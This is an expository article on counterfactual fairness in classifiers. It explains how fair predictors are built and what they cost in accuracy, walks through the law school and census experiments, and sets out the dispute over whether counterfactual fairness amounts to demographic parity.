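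A third experiment used 48,842 census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. With no restrictions on the causal graph, the audit found no clear discrimination by sex, with a wide margin of uncertainty. When the researchers ruled out graphs in which features such as occupation directly affect sex, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

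These ranges cover disagreement about the graph and variation from resampling. Every model behind them has linear equations, additive errors and no hidden causes, so each person has the same background variables in both worlds. If we gave the procedure the data from Silva's example, it would find no association between group and feature, and would normally draw no arrow between them. The estimated switch rate would then be zero with almost no uncertainty, even if the true rate was 100%.

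## How is a classifier built to pass the test, and what does passing cost?

A designer can guarantee a pass by using only inputs that the protected attribute does not influence. These are the non-descendants of $A$: the background variables, and any recorded features that no chain of arrows from $A$ reaches. Kusner and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that every function of non-descendants is counterfactually fair. The proof applies the three steps to a set of inputs $W$ that contains neither $A$ nor any of its descendants:

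1. Abduction gives a value $u$, or several possible values.
2. Action replaces the equation for $A$. The equations that determine $W$ contain neither $A$ nor its descendants, so they give the same results as before.
3. Prediction therefore finds $W_{A \leftarrow a}(u) = W_{A \leftarrow a'}(u)$ for every possible $u$, and any predictor $g(W)$ gives the same output in both groups.

Kusner and colleagues state the result for distributions, but the argument gives equality for every $u$, so such a predictor meets even the strictest version of the criterion. The converse doesn't hold, because the car-and-race score uses both race and a descendant of race and still passes when their effects cancel. Kusner and colleagues don't expect effects to cancel like this in general.

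Lemma 1 also permits inputs that influence $A$. For example, a lender could use the race of an applicant's mother and still pass, because it influences the applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues argue that the list of protected attributes would then be incomplete, since a list that includes race should also include the mother's race.

### Three levels of assumption

How much a designer can put into $W$ depends on how much the designer is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

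- Level 1 uses only recorded features that are not descendants of $A$. The designer needs to know which features $A$ can influence, but needs no equations.
- Level 2 adds hidden causes of the recorded features, such as a student's knowledge. These causes influence the features only probabilistically, so a record gives a distribution over them.
- Level 3 assumes a fully deterministic model, for example one with additive errors. The designer subtracts the part of each feature that the model attributes to its recorded causes and uses the remainder as an input.

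Level 1 is the safest but often leaves very few usable features. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, predict income from census records and assume that sex does not influence age, race or native country. A Level 1 predictor could use those three features but would have to ignore education, occupation and working hours. For law school applicants, Kusner and colleagues think that race and sex affect every recorded score, so a Level 1 predictor could use none of them.

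### The FairLearning algorithm

For Levels 2 and 3, Kusner and colleagues give a training procedure called FairLearning. It needs a causal model and a set of training records with known outcomes:

1. For each person in the training data, draw $m$ values of $U$ from the posterior given that person's $x$ and $a$.
2. Replace the person's record with $m$ copies, one for each value drawn.
3. Fit a predictor $g$ to the enlarged data, using only $U$ and the recorded non-descendants of $A$ as inputs.
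4. For a new applicant, compute the posterior for $U$ and report the average of $g$ over it.

The predictor $g$ can be anything from a logistic regression to a neural network. The protected attribute and its descendants are still used, but only to infer $U$.

Lemma 1 covers $g$, which takes $U$ as an input. It doesn't cover the average reported in the last step, because that average is a function of the applicant's record, including $A$ and its descendants. The average therefore needs a separate check, and it passes the deterministic test only if the actual and counterfactual records lead to the same number.

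They do in a linear model with normal errors. Suppose each feature is

$$X_j = b_j + w_j A + c_j K + E_j$$

where $K$ is the hidden cause and the $E_j$ are independent normal errors. Abduction subtracts $b_j + w_j a$ from each feature and estimates $K$ from the remainders, or residuals. Moving the person to group $a'$ changes $X_j$ by $w_j(a' - a)$, and it changes the amount to subtract by exactly as much. The residuals stay the same, so the posterior and the average do too.

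The average can fail when the insurer records only whether a car is red. Suppose the insurer uses $g = 3U$, which is fair by Lemma 1, but knows only that Ada is in group 1 and drives a red car. Her $U$ must then be above 0, with an average of 0.80, so the insurer reports 2.4. Had she been in the other group, she might still have driven a red car, and the insurer would have inferred a $U$ above 2 and reported 7.1. More probably, she would have driven a car of another colour, and the insurer would have reported −0.2. So the reported score depends on her race, although $g$ does not.

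Kusner and colleagues accept that the distribution of $U$ usually depends on $A$ when the record leaves $U$ uncertain, but they attribute the resulting differences to comparing different people. That explanation doesn't apply here, because all three scores are Ada's. A designer working at Level 2 should therefore run the deterministic test on the finished score, unless the posterior depends only on residuals.

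### Why adding the protected attribute is not a general remedy

Least squares on the car and race gave a fair score in the red-car model because race had no effect on accidents. To see what happens otherwise, keep $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and let the outcome depend on the feature directly:

$$Y = cU + dX$$

Since $U = (X - \alpha A)/\beta$, the outcome is an exact linear function of $X$ and $A$:

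$$Y = \left(\frac{c}{\beta} + d\right)X - \frac{c\alpha}{\beta}A$$

Least squares finds this function, because nothing else predicts without error. If a person's group changes from $a$ to $a'$, $X$ changes by $\alpha(a' - a)$ and the score by $d\alpha(a' - a)$. The earlier university example, where the protected attribute affects the outcome directly, has the form $Y = cU + eA$. The same substitution gives

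$$Y = \frac{c}{\beta}X + \left(e - \frac{c\alpha}{\beta}\right)A$$

and the score changes by $e(a' - a)$. In both cases the regression reproduces $Y$ perfectly, along with whatever effect $A$ has on $Y$. (Kusner and colleagues reach the same verdicts. The coefficients they print for $U$ in these two cases don't match this derivation, but their terms in $A$ do.)

To illustrate the direct effect of a feature, they describe a city that predicts arrests to decide where to send police. Segregated housing makes a resident's neighbourhood depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. With invented numbers, let $X = 2A + U$ measure how heavily the police patrol a resident's neighbourhood, and let $Y = 3U + X$ be the arrest rate. As before, half of the residents are in each group and $U$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Least squares gives $4X - 6A$. A resident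 with $A = 1$ and $X = 3$ scores 6, but with $A = 0$ she would have had $X = 1$ and a score of 4.

FairLearning regresses $Y$ on $U$ alone. Since $Y = 4U + 2A$ and $A$ averages one half, the result is $4U + 1$, and the resident scores 5 in either group. The score is fair, but it is 1 too low for everyone in group 1 and 1 too high for everyone in group 0.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on records of 21,790 students from 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from college grades and entrance test scores, with race and sex as the protected attributes, and kept a fifth of the records for testing. As in the later study by Russell and colleagues, they used one model with a hidden cause, knowledge (Level 2), and another with additive errors (Level 3). For the additive model, they regressed college grades and test scores on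 race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year grades.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, test score, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, test score | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Additive errors | Residuals of grades and test score | 0.918 |

The additive model's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and the knowledge model's is about 6% higher. Nearly half of the additive model's increase comes from leaving out race and sex, as the unaware predictor also does. The table has no constant prediction for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the features' predictive value the two models keep.

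The additive model keeps everything in the two scores that race and sex do not explain, while the knowledge model keeps only what the scores have in common. Either could predict more accurately whatever the true causal structure is, so the additive model's lower error is not evidence that its assumptions are better. The knowledge model also treats the entrance test as a Poisson variable, a random count whose spread grows with its mean. Its posterior therefore depends on more than residuals, and its averaged score is not guaranteed to pass the deterministic fairness test.

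To check the two ordinary predictors for unfairness, the researchers assumed that the knowledge model was true. They fitted it to the data, generated students with their recorded race and sex, and generated them again with a different race or sex. Then they fitted the predictors to both sets and plotted the distributions of predicted grades. The two curves should coincide if a predictor is fair. The full predictor's curves differed under every change of race but not under a change of sex. The unaware predictor's results were similar, with smaller gaps.

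The result for sex reflects the fitted model more than the predictors. The model's weights on college grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and its weight on the entrance test was 1.1 for both, so changing a student's sex barely changed the features. Matching curves are also weaker evidence than they look, because two students could swap predictions without changing the curves.

The obvious criticism is that the test data came from the model the method assumes. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally assess causal methods this way, because the aim is to see how a method behaves with limited data when its assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a check on the algorithm. But a law school can't use the experiment to find out whether its own predictor is unfair, because that depends on whether the knowledge model is right.

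### Penalties and symmetric features

Some later methods let the predictor use every feature but discourage dependence on $A$. A common approach, used by Russell and colleagues, is to penalize differences between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) describes the two extremes. With a penalty weight of zero, the predictor learns all the inequity in the data. As the weight grows without limit, the predictor can end up giving everyone the same prediction, which is perfectly fair but useless. Any weight in between is a compromise and doesn't guarantee that the predictor passes the test.

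Zuo, Khalili and Zhang guarantee that a predictor passes by changing its inputs. For each person, they infer $u$ and compute the features that the person would have in every other group. They then combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, meaning one that ignores the order of its inputs. They use the average, and give the predictor this average and $u$. In the red-car model, Ada's actual car scores 3 and her counterfactual car scores 1, so her inputs are 2 and $u = 1$. If she had been in the other group, her actual car would have scored 1 and her counterfactual car 3, so the inputs would have been the same. Any predictor trained on such inputs passes, so the designer can minimise error in the usual way without adding a fairness penalty.

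They compared the methods on 65,123 census records, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 with sex as the protected attribute. A neural network learned the hidden causes and generated the counterfactuals. These are the results under one of their two causal models:

| Method | Accuracy | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.4% | 0.234 |
| Adding counterfactual people to the training data | 79.5% | 0.172 |
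| Penalty | 78.8% | 0.087 |
| Symmetric features | 79.5% | 0.013 |
| Hidden causes and non-descendants only | 76.0% | 0 |

The symmetric features recover most of the accuracy that the strictest method loses. Their total effect is small but not zero, as it would be if the theorem held exactly. This is probably because the theorem assumes exact counterfactuals, so that computing the counterfactual of a counterfactual returns the original record, and a trained network does this only approximately. On the law school data, with sex as the protected attribute, the total effect stayed further from zero. It fell from 0.135 to 0.066 under one causal model, but only from 0.134 to 0.108 under the other, where the penalty did slightly better.

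### The smallest possible loss

Zhou and colleagues ask how accurate a counterfactually fair predictor can be. They assume an invertible model in which $U$ is independent of $A$, and they start from the best unconstrained predictor, $\phi^*$. With two groups, the best fair predictor is

$$\phi_{CF}(x, a) = P(A = a)\,\phi^*(x, a) + P(A = a')\,\phi^*(x', a')$$

It is the average of the person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the size of each group. For the resident in the policing example, the two predictions are 6 and 4 and the groups are equal in size, so she scores 5, the same as under FairLearning.

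The proof considers everyone who shares one value of $u$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be their expected outcomes in groups 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the share of people in group 1. A fair predictor must give all of them a single number. The number with the smallest average squared error is $p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0$. It misses the expected outcome by $(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ in group 1 and by $p(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ in group 0. Squaring these errors, weighting them by group size and averaging over $U$ gives the excess error:

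$$R_{CF} - R^* = p(1-p)\,E_U\big[(\mu_1(U) - \mu_0(U))^2\big]$$

No counterfactually fair predictor can do better under these assumptions. In the red-car model the added error is zero, because race does not affect accidents. In the policing example it is $\tfrac14 \times 2^2 = 1$, which matches the error found above. For classifiers that output probabilities and are scored by cross-entropy, a standard measure of error, the added error is the conditional mutual information $I(A; Y \mid U)$, which measures how much knowing a person's group helps predict the outcome once $U$ is known.

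The formula gives the total excess error but not how it is divided between the groups. If group 1 made up only 10% of residents, the excess error in the policing example would drop to 0.36. But the fair score would then be $4U + 0.2$, which is 1.8 too low for group 1 and only 0.2 too high for group 0. The minority's scores would account for nearly all of the excess error. Whether that harms its members depends on how the score is used. Here a low score means fewer police, but a low prediction of someone's medical needs could mean less treatment.

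The loss of accuracy is also a drawback only if the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict. In the policing example, the extra error is exactly the part of the arrest rate that comes from heavier policing of one group's neighbourhoods. Removing that part makes the classifier less accurate for a city that wants to predict where arrests will happen, but may not make it any less accurate for a city that wants to predict where crime happens.

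Designers can also reduce the excess error by accepting some unfairness. Zhou and colleagues tried mixing the fair prediction with the unconstrained one. If the fair prediction has weight $\lambda$, the gap between a person's two scores is multiplied by $1 - \lambda$, and the excess error is $\lambda^2$ times that of the fair prediction alone. An even mixture halves the gap with a quarter of the excess error. In the policing example, the resident would score 5.5 in her own group and 4.5 in the other, and the excess error would be 0.25.

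All of this requires correct counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the estimated features are off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the predictor changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features, the total effect is at most $L\varepsilon$. Suppose the designer in the policing example thinks that race changes $X$ by 2.5 when it really changes it by 2. The predictor $4X - 6A$ has $L = 4$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the limit is 2. The resident's combined score is 4 but would have been 6 in the other group, so the effect reaches the limit. The bound is reassuring only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and data alone may not show whether it is.

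### How the methods compare

In an invertible model, $u$ determines a person's record in every group. The symmetric features therefore add no information to $u$, and a flexible enough predictor trained on $u$ alone could match the best fair predictor. In practice the methods differ because some inputs are easier to learn from. Guldogan and colleagues compared three of the methods using linear predictors. The table gives mean squared errors, with one row from Zuo, Khalili and Zhang for comparison.

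| Data and protected attribute | No constraint | $U$ only | Symmetric features | Combined predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race (Guldogan and colleagues) | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.828 |
| Law school, sex (Zuo and colleagues) | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.869 | not tested |
| Invented nonlinear data (Guldogan and colleagues) | 0.377 | 1.112 | 0.832 | 0.826 |

On the law school data, fairness across race raises the error by about 9% with every method. For sex, symmetric features barely raise the error, as expected given its weak effect on the scores, but they leave some unfairness. On the invented data, the protected attribute has a large effect, and even the best fair method more than doubles the error. The predictor that uses only $U$ does even worse because a straight line in $U$ fits these data badly.

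Generali Lince and colleagues also adjust the output of a finished predictor, but to pass their version of the test, which draws new noise in the counterfactual world. Because a student then has no single counterfactual record to average with, they average predictions across groups at the same rank. Suppose a girl's predicted grade of 70 is higher than 80% of those for girls with her ability, and the boy at the same rank among boys of that ability has a predicted grade of 76. If the groups are equal in size, both receive 73.

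On real data, the adjustment divides ability into intervals and compares students within each one. Narrower intervals group more similar students but contain fewer of them. With the best width, the bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of records, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. The adjustment requires neither retraining nor known outcomes.

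### Fair ranges instead of fair scores

Guldogan and colleagues leave the predictor unchanged and make only its margin of error fair. They build on conformal prediction, which turns a prediction into a range with a chosen chance of containing the true outcome. The usual version measures the prediction errors for a set of people with known outcomes and finds the distance $q$ that about 90% of those errors do not exceed. For a new person, the range includes every outcome within $q$ of the prediction. It contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time if the new person is statistically interchangeable with the earlier ones.

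These ranges inherit any unfairness in the predictor. If $q$ is 2, the resident in the policing example gets a range from 4 to 8, but she would have got 2 to 6 in the other group. Guldogan and colleagues measure each possible outcome's distance from both the actual and the counterfactual prediction, take the average, maximum or minimum of the two distances, and find $q$ from the results. If $q$ is again 2 and they use the average, her range is 3 to 7 in either group.

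On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, the ordinary ranges averaged 2.85 grade units in length. On average, about 40% of the area covered by a student's actual and counterfactual ranges was in only one of them. The fair ranges were identical in both worlds, still contained the true grade 90% of the time, and averaged 3.11 units. Retraining the predictor to be fair gave slightly shorter ranges of about 2.97 units but made the predictions less accurate.

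When the researchers added noise to the counterfactuals, the mismatch between the fair ranges rose from zero to between 3% and 4%. The method protects a student only if the school uses the range. The underlying prediction still depends on race, so a school that ranks applicants by that prediction would be as unfair as before.

### When another policy would please everyone more

A more serious objection than the loss of accuracy is that counterfactual fairness can lead to decisions that every decision-maker would reject, including those who most want to help a disadvantaged group.

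A hypothetical college has 100 places and 200 applicants, half from each of two racial groups. In group 0, 60 applicants have high test scores and 40 have low ones. In group 1, 40 have high scores and 60 have low ones. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating and low scorers have a 40% chance. Race affects scores in varied ways, so any applicant might have had either a high or a low score if they had been in the other group. The college chooses a probability of admission for each combination of group and score.

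Suppose the highest of these probabilities is 90%, for high scorers in group 0. Counterfactual fairness requires each of them to have the same overall chance of admission in group 1, where they might have had a high or a low score. That chance is an average of the probabilities for high and low scorers in group 1. Neither can exceed 90%, so both must equal 90%. The same reasoning in the other direction then gives everyone in group 0 a probability of 90%. The only counterfactually fair policy is therefore a lottery that ignores test scores, and with 100 places, each applicant must have a 50% chance of admission.

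The lottery admits about 50 applicants from each group, and about 60 of the 100 graduate. If the college instead admitted 45 high scorers from group 0, and all 40 high scorers and 15 low scorers from group 1, it would have 55 students from group 1, and about 74 of the 100 would graduate. Economists call the lottery Pareto dominated because anyone who wants more graduates, more students from group 1 or both would prefer this alternative.

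The result extends beyond this example. Suppose decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, and disagree only about the value of diversity. Then every policy that is not dominated sets one cut-off for each group. Counterfactual fairness imposes a condition for each kind of record, and these cut-offs can rarely satisfy them all. Under some technical conditions, counterfactually fair policies are dominated for almost every possible distribution of applicants.

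The lottery follows only if the counterfactuals are sufficiently uncertain. If being in group 1 lowers everybody's score by the same 10 points, a college can set the cut-off 10 points lower for group 1. Every applicant would then get the same decision in either group, so the policy is counterfactually fair. If the chance of graduating rises with the score in the same way in both groups, no other policy yields both more graduates and more students from group 1. The objection depends partly on how the actual and counterfactual worlds are linked, which we can't learn from data. Supporters of the objection can reasonably say that an identical effect on everyone is implausible. But many methods for building fair predictors assume an invertible model, in which the lottery argument doesn't apply. A designer who doubts that model could use the approximate standard of Russell and colleagues, which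 tolerates small differences and occasional exceptions.

Another reply is that policies shouldn't be compared only by the number of graduates and the composition of the class, because that gives no weight to whether an individual would have got the same decision in another group. Someone who thinks, like the court in the Carson case, that the law protects persons and not classes may accept fewer graduates for the sake of equal treatment. The policy that does better on graduates and composition also uses different cut-offs by race, which may be unlawful. If the college instead admitted all 100 high scorers, about 80 would graduate but only 40 would come from group 1, so a decision-maker who cared enough about diversity would prefer the lottery. Still, ignoring academic preparation is a large sacrifice, and few people who favour counterfactual fairness are likely to have had such a lottery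 in mind.

### What happens after the decision

A counterfactually fair decision can also leave outcomes unequal. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a borrower who can repay a loan but could not if they belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender makes the same decision for both versions of the borrower. If it approves both, the first repays and the second defaults, which worsens their credit record.

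They also give a numerical example in which people respond to a score. The outcome is $Y = U_1 + U_2 + A$, where the group $A$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the fair predictor is $U_1 + U_2$. To raise their scores, people increase both background variables by 1, so the new outcome is $U_1 + U_2 + 2 + A$. Everyone's outcome rises by 2, but each person's outcome would still differ by 2 if they were in the other group, as it did at the start. They prove that some difference always remains if the outcome differed to begin with and people's responses depend only on their background variables and the prediction. They therefore propose applying the test to the later outcome instead of the prediction, which requires a model of how people respond.

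Kusner and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which banks lend fairly to business owners but customers continue to avoid businesses that women own. They concede that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match each business's chance of success. But they expect fair lending to increase the share of successful businesses owned by women, which could gradually change customers' habits and reduce the discrimination. The predictor in the numerical example cannot have this effect, because the equation for $Y$ stays the same whatever the lender does.

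## Is passing the test the same as giving every group equal rates?

Passing the test leads to equal rates under an assumption that most published models make, but equal rates are weak evidence that a classifier passes. If the two were equivalent, an auditor could skip the causal model and compare acceptance rates. Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter come close to claiming this equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They argue that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity (equal rates across groups), and that a trivial change makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva replied that neither criterion implies the other.

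The US Supreme Court treated the two questions differently in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a case that Anthis and Veitch (2023) cite in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. The Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination and wanted evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

### Why a fair score usually gives equal rates

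In the insurance example, the car-and-race score equals $3U$ for every driver, where $U$ is the driver's aggressiveness. $U$ has the same distribution in both groups, so the score does too. If $U$ is normal, 25% of each group scores above 2 and pays the surcharge. Under the car-only score, which fails the test, 37% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 pay it.

Kusner and colleagues gave a general version of this result in the supplement to their 2017 paper, as Lemma 2. Suppose a predictor uses some background variables $U'$ and some recorded features $W$. The lemma requires that $A$ and $X$ together determine $U'$, and that $W$ is independent of $A$ once $U'$ is known. The discussion around the lemma also assumes that $U'$ itself is independent of $A$. The proof is then one line:

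$$P(u', w \mid a) = P(u' \mid a)\,P(w \mid u', a) = P(u')\,P(w \mid u')$$

The right side doesn't contain $a$, so the inputs have the same distribution in every group, and so does any prediction computed from them. $A$ and $X$ determine $U'$, so the designer can use its true value instead of an estimate.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove a similar result for any predictor that meets Definition 5. Averaging both sides of that definition over the records in group $a$ gives

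$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a)$$

The left side is the rate at which group $a$ actually receives output $y$. The right side is the rate at which its members would have received it in group $a'$. If $U$ is independent of $A$, the two groups have the same mix of background values, so the right side is also the actual rate for group $a'$. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) had proved this a few months earlier in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*.

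Auditors can use this result as an easy check, because if a predictor's rates differ between groups, either it fails the test or the background variables depend on $A$. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) uses the same implication, in a model without hidden common causes, so that a statistical test for parity can also refute counterfactual fairness.

### When a fair score gives unequal rates

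Rosenblatt and Witter defend the independence of $U$ and $A$ partly on moral grounds. If $U$ stands for what a person deserves credit for, they argue, it should not depend on race or sex. But whether $U$ and $A$ are independent in a particular data set also depends on how people came to be in it.

Fawkes and colleagues raise the case of law school applicants with a disability that limits how long they can study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability, $U$, is spread evenly between 40 and 100 in people with and without the disability. A person's test score equals their ability, minus 20 points if they have the disability, and only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants without the disability then have abilities between 60 and 100, with an average of 80. Applicants with the disability need an ability of at least 80 to score 60, so their average ability is 90.

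A predictor equal to $U$ is counterfactually fair. If the school admits everyone with $U$ above 85, it admits 75% of the disabled applicants and 37.5% of the others. An analyst who assumed that $U$ was independent of disability among applicants would see average test scores of 70 for disabled applicants and 80 for the others, and conclude that the disability lowers scores by 10 points. Adding 10 points to each disabled applicant's score equalises the averages but still underrates each of them by 10 points.

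Silva answers that a counterfactually fair predictor would recognise such applicants, because it would normally rate a disabled applicant at least as highly as a non-disabled applicant with the same test score. This is true here even under the analyst's wrong model, but the disabled applicant's advantage is 10 points when it should be 20. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that if a designer fits a model with independent background variables when no such model is correct, the result is demographic parity in the data with no causal guarantee.

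Fawkes and colleagues also show that data can sometimes rule out independence. The Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records, includes everyone in the census who worked and earned more than a small minimum. Men are about 2.1 times as likely as women to meet these criteria. If the background variables were independent of sex within the data, a woman's chance of being included had she been a man would have to be 2.1 times her actual chance. This is impossible for a woman who meets the criteria, because her actual chance is already 1 and a probability can't exceed 1. The argument assumes independence in the general population, which Fawkes and colleagues accept as an approximation for birth sex but not for race.

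Rates can also differ because a predictor uses a feature that is associated with $A$ but not caused by it. Suppose young people are more likely to emigrate, so that 60% of locals are over 40 but only 40% of immigrants are. A bank that lends to everyone over 40 and no one else passes the test with respect to immigration, because changing where someone comes from does not change their age. But it lends to 60% of locals and 40% of immigrants. Lemma 2 doesn't cover this bank, because age is not independent of $A$.

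*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* reports a real example with classifiers that detect blond hair in photographs. Training a classifier to treat a photograph and its sex-changed counterpart alike cut the switch rate from 10.3% to 2.5%. But the largest gap in prediction rates between the sexes, among photographs with the same correct label, rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to hair length, which is correlated with sex but which they do not count as an effect of it. After the training, altering the hair length in a photograph changed 20% of predictions, up from 15%. A method that reduced the dependence on hair length narrowed the gap to 13 points, with a switch rate of 4.4%.

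### From equal rates back to the test

Rosenblatt and Witter's argument in the other direction uses a very short construction. Take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity:

1. Compute its output for a person's record.
2. Define that output to be the person's background variable, $u$.
3. Report $u$ as the new prediction.

Parity makes $u$ independent of the protected attribute, as a background variable must be. Changing someone's group does not change background variables, so the new predictor gives the same prediction and is counterfactually fair. It also makes exactly the same predictions as the old predictor.

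A model can accept applicants from every group at equal rates and still fail the test, as an invented example shows. Two groups each have four applicants, with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A college accepts scores above 0.75, so it accepts one applicant in four from each group. In one possible world, each applicant would have had the same score as a member of the other group. In another, an applicant with score $s$ would have had a score of $1 - s$.

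| Score | Decision | Other group, same score | Other group, score $1 - s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | accept | accept | reject |
| 0.6 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.4 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.1 | reject | reject | accept |

The rates are equal in both worlds, but in the second world, half of the decisions would switch if the applicant were in the other group, including every acceptance. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a continuous version of this pair of worlds to prove that the distributions of outcomes don't determine counterfactuals. Under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, the college would count as fair in either world, because $u$ is defined from the decision without working out what the applicant's score would have been.

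Silva calls this mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as if it were real. The $u$ in the proof has the statistical properties of a background variable, but nothing connects it to the causes of anyone's score. Silva adds that, conversely, an adversary could take a predictor with demographic parity and choose a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor unfair.

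Rosenblatt and Witter do say that they are free to build a causal model of their choice, and they acknowledge an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model. Read literally, their theorem is correct, because every predictor with demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model. But an auditor wants to know whether a predictor is fair under a model that describes the applicants, and a model made up to fit the predictor can't establish that. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis that appeared after Silva's reply, still repeats the stronger reading that the two criteria are equivalent, and counts this against counterfactual fairness.

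Generali Lince and colleagues produced equal rates without full counterfactual fairness in a simulation where ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. A method that enforces demographic parity removed all of the difference between the groups' predictions, but a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness remained when measured with redrawn noise. The method had matched people with high feature values in one group to people with high feature values in the other, although their abilities were opposite.

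### The law school comparison

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six methods on the law school data, predicting first-year grades with linear models. Three were their versions of Kusner and colleagues' Levels 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth was an ordinary regression on every variable, including race and sex. The other two adjusted that regression's predictions until the groups matched.

The simpler adjustment, Listing 1, assumes that predictions are normal in each group. It converts a prediction $\bar{y}$ into a number of standard deviations from the group's mean and applies that number to the whole population:

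$$\hat{y} = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\bar{y} - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

Listing 2 drops the normality assumption and uses ranks. Someone at the 80th percentile of their group receives the prediction at the 80th percentile of the population.

The test for parity was the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's predictions together and measures how much the groups' average ranks differ. The groups were the four combinations of race (Black or white) and sex. A large value of the test statistic, $H$, means a large difference.

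| Method | $H$ | p-value | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 829 | below $10^{-178}$ | 0.881 |
| "Level 1" | 221 | below $10^{-46}$ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.346 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 69.3 | below $10^{-14}$ | 0.908 |
| Listing 1 | 0.165 | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Listing 2 | 0.035 | 0.998 | 0.921 |

They conclude that the two adjustments beat all three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed, and report similar findings on loan data and simulated health data. The table supports this conclusion for Level 2, which is less accurate and needs a slow estimation of hidden causes, but not for Level 3, which has a smaller error than either adjustment.

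Silva also objects to the Level 1 entry. Level 1 has no usable features in the law school model, so Rosenblatt and Witter substituted a regression on every feature except race and sex. This regression is fairness through unawareness, the approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

Level 3 assumes that the residuals of college grades and test scores are independent of race and sex. The Kruskal–Wallis test rejects this, with p-values of 0.013 for grades and about $3 \times 10^{-18}$ for test scores. Rosenblatt and Witter describe Level 3 as an algorithm that is ostensibly counterfactually fair but violates a necessary condition. Silva replies that calling it fair means nothing if the causal model is wrong. On either account, comparing the groups was useful because it exposed a causal model that doesn't fit the data.

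The experiment did not test whether the adjusted predictions are counterfactually fair under any independent causal model, which depends on how a person's score in one group relates to the score she would have had in the other. In the earlier example, test scores have mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and mean 60 and standard deviation 20 in group 1. If the groups are equal in size, the whole population has mean 55 and standard deviation 16.6. Listing 1 turns the group 1 candidate's score of 100 into $55 + 2(16.6) = 88.2$. If she would have kept her rank, she would have scored 70 in group 0, which also becomes 88.2, and the adjustment passes. But if the cross-world correlation were 0.8, her score in group 0 would have averaged 66, which becomes 81.5, and the adjustment fails. Silva accepts that, given strong enough causal assumptions, demographic parity can imply counterfactual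 fairness.

### Keeping the order within groups

Some of the six methods also ranked people differently. Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 Black men at random and compared their order under each method. The ordinary regression and the two adjustments gave the same order, because the adjustments never change the order within a group. Each of the three levels gave a different order from the regression and from the other two levels.

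Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair algorithm should preserve group order. If one person does better than another in the same group under the unfair predictions, she should also do better under the fair ones. They reason that both people faced the same unfair conditions, and that an algorithm that reverses their order without explanation is hard to trust.

The weak point is the premise that members of a group face the same conditions. Clara, the academic with 12 papers, would have had 18 if parenthood had not reduced her output. Suppose a childless woman in her department has 14 and lost none. Preserving the order among women keeps the colleague ahead. A predictor that averages each woman's actual and counterfactual records puts Clara ahead, 15 to 14, because it accounts for the papers she lost to parenthood.

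Silva also asks why an unfair predictor's ranking should be preserved. In a rerun of the plot with students' true first-year grades, the regression's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by grades. Methods that use different information in such noisy data will rank people differently, so the disagreement between the levels doesn't indicate an error.

Rosenblatt and Witter prove that group order and counterfactual fairness can conflict. In their example, a predictor rewards charm in short people and lack of charm in tall people, and each person is equally likely to be charming or not. The problem is that, like the lender that uses the month of birth, this predictor meets Definition 5 only if nobody knows who is charming.

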